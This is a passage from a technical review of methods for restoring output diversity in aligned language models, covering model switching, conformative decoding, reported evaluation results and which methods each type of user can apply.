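The software switches only between words, and the base model writes more of the text when the threshold is higher. At a threshold of 40%, the base model would choose the hobby, because its most likely suggestion, gardening, has a probability of only 30%. The aligned model would then write most of the predictable words around it. This is nearly the reverse of the earlier experiment by Yang, Li and Holtzman, in which an aligned model supplied words where the base model was uncertain, which made the answers less varied.

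The best version improved diversity and quality jointly by 21.3% over the strongest comparable method. When diversity was measured by meaning, it could reach an area of 0.360 on the plot, compared with 0.104 for the aligned model at different temperatures. Choosing between the models at random also made the wording more varied but increased diversity of meaning much less. Switching between two aligned models brought almost no improvement.

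Four expert annotators compared the method with the aligned model alone on prompts from NoveltyBench. They judged the method's answers more diverse 79% of the time and rated their quality at 4.04 out of 5, compared with 2.83 for the aligned model. The reward model had scored the two about equally, so the higher rating is encouraging but hard to explain. On prompts from real conversations, the advantage was smaller, at 64% for diversity and 3.83 against 3.44 for quality.

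At high thresholds, one of the models sometimes ended its answers too early. Software can detect most of these answers by their length and regenerate them.

### Conformative decoding

Peeperkorn and colleagues mix the two models' probabilities at every token. The software first finds the tokens that the aligned model would allow under top-p sampling, then gives each a new score:

score(i) = (1 − w) × log p_aligned(i) + w × log p_base(i)

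The weight w sets the base model's influence. (The published version uses a weight γ on the aligned model, although the accompanying text says that a higher γ increases diversity. The experiments used 0.5, where the two readings agree.)

The hobby example shows why the effect is limited. With top-p at 0.95, the aligned model can produce only gardening and a walking group, at about 95% and 5%. Mixing in the base model with equal weight changes this to 82% and 18%, but painting, chess and choirs remain impossible. Mixing before discarding any tokens would lower gardening to about 70% and keep all five hobbies. Peeperkorn and colleagues tried this order and diversity increased more, but the outputs were often poor.

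On the story prompts, conformative decoding significantly increased variety in four of five models without making the stories less like human ones. The researchers describe the gains as modest. In the fifth model, Llama 3.1 8B, stories written from the same prompt became less varied in wording. That model had lost the least diversity in alignment, so the method may mainly help models that have lost a lot.

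### What the base model brings back

Merging, switching and conformative decoding can all weaken a value that a developer has trained into a model, because they draw on the base model, which never learned that value. Sumita and colleagues warn that merged models may lose some of the safety behaviour they learned in alignment. Switching could be a particular problem for honesty, because the base model takes over where it is uncertain, which in an answer about a treaty may be the date. Wang and colleagues designed their method for open-ended tasks and advise against relying on it in safety-critical ones. After adding any of these methods, a developer should measure again how often the value appears in the model's outputs.

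### Who can use each method

| Method | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Varied prefixes at generation | Control of the prompt |
| Higher temperature | A service that offers the setting |
| Prefix-conditioned or distribution-matching SFT | Fine-tuning access and suitable examples |
| DivPO | Fine-tuning access with DPO, and a way to score answers |
| Soft Preference Learning, scaled rewards | The weights and control of the training code |
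| Merging | The weights of both the base and aligned models |
| Switching, conformative decoding | Both models running together, usually with access to their probabilities |

People who use a model only through a commercial interface are limited to the methods in the first two rows, plus verbalized sampling and other changes to the prompt. Some providers also offer fine-tuning, and Dierking and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini with both SFT and DPO. With such a service, a developer could upload either examples with different prefixes or pairs chosen by DivPO. DivPO does not need the model's probabilities if the developer judges rarity by word frequency or with another language model.

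These users cannot use the remaining methods, because they cannot change the provider's training code and most commercial developers do not release the base model. Someone running an open model can use any of these methods, but the ones that combine the model with its base version work only if its creators released both.
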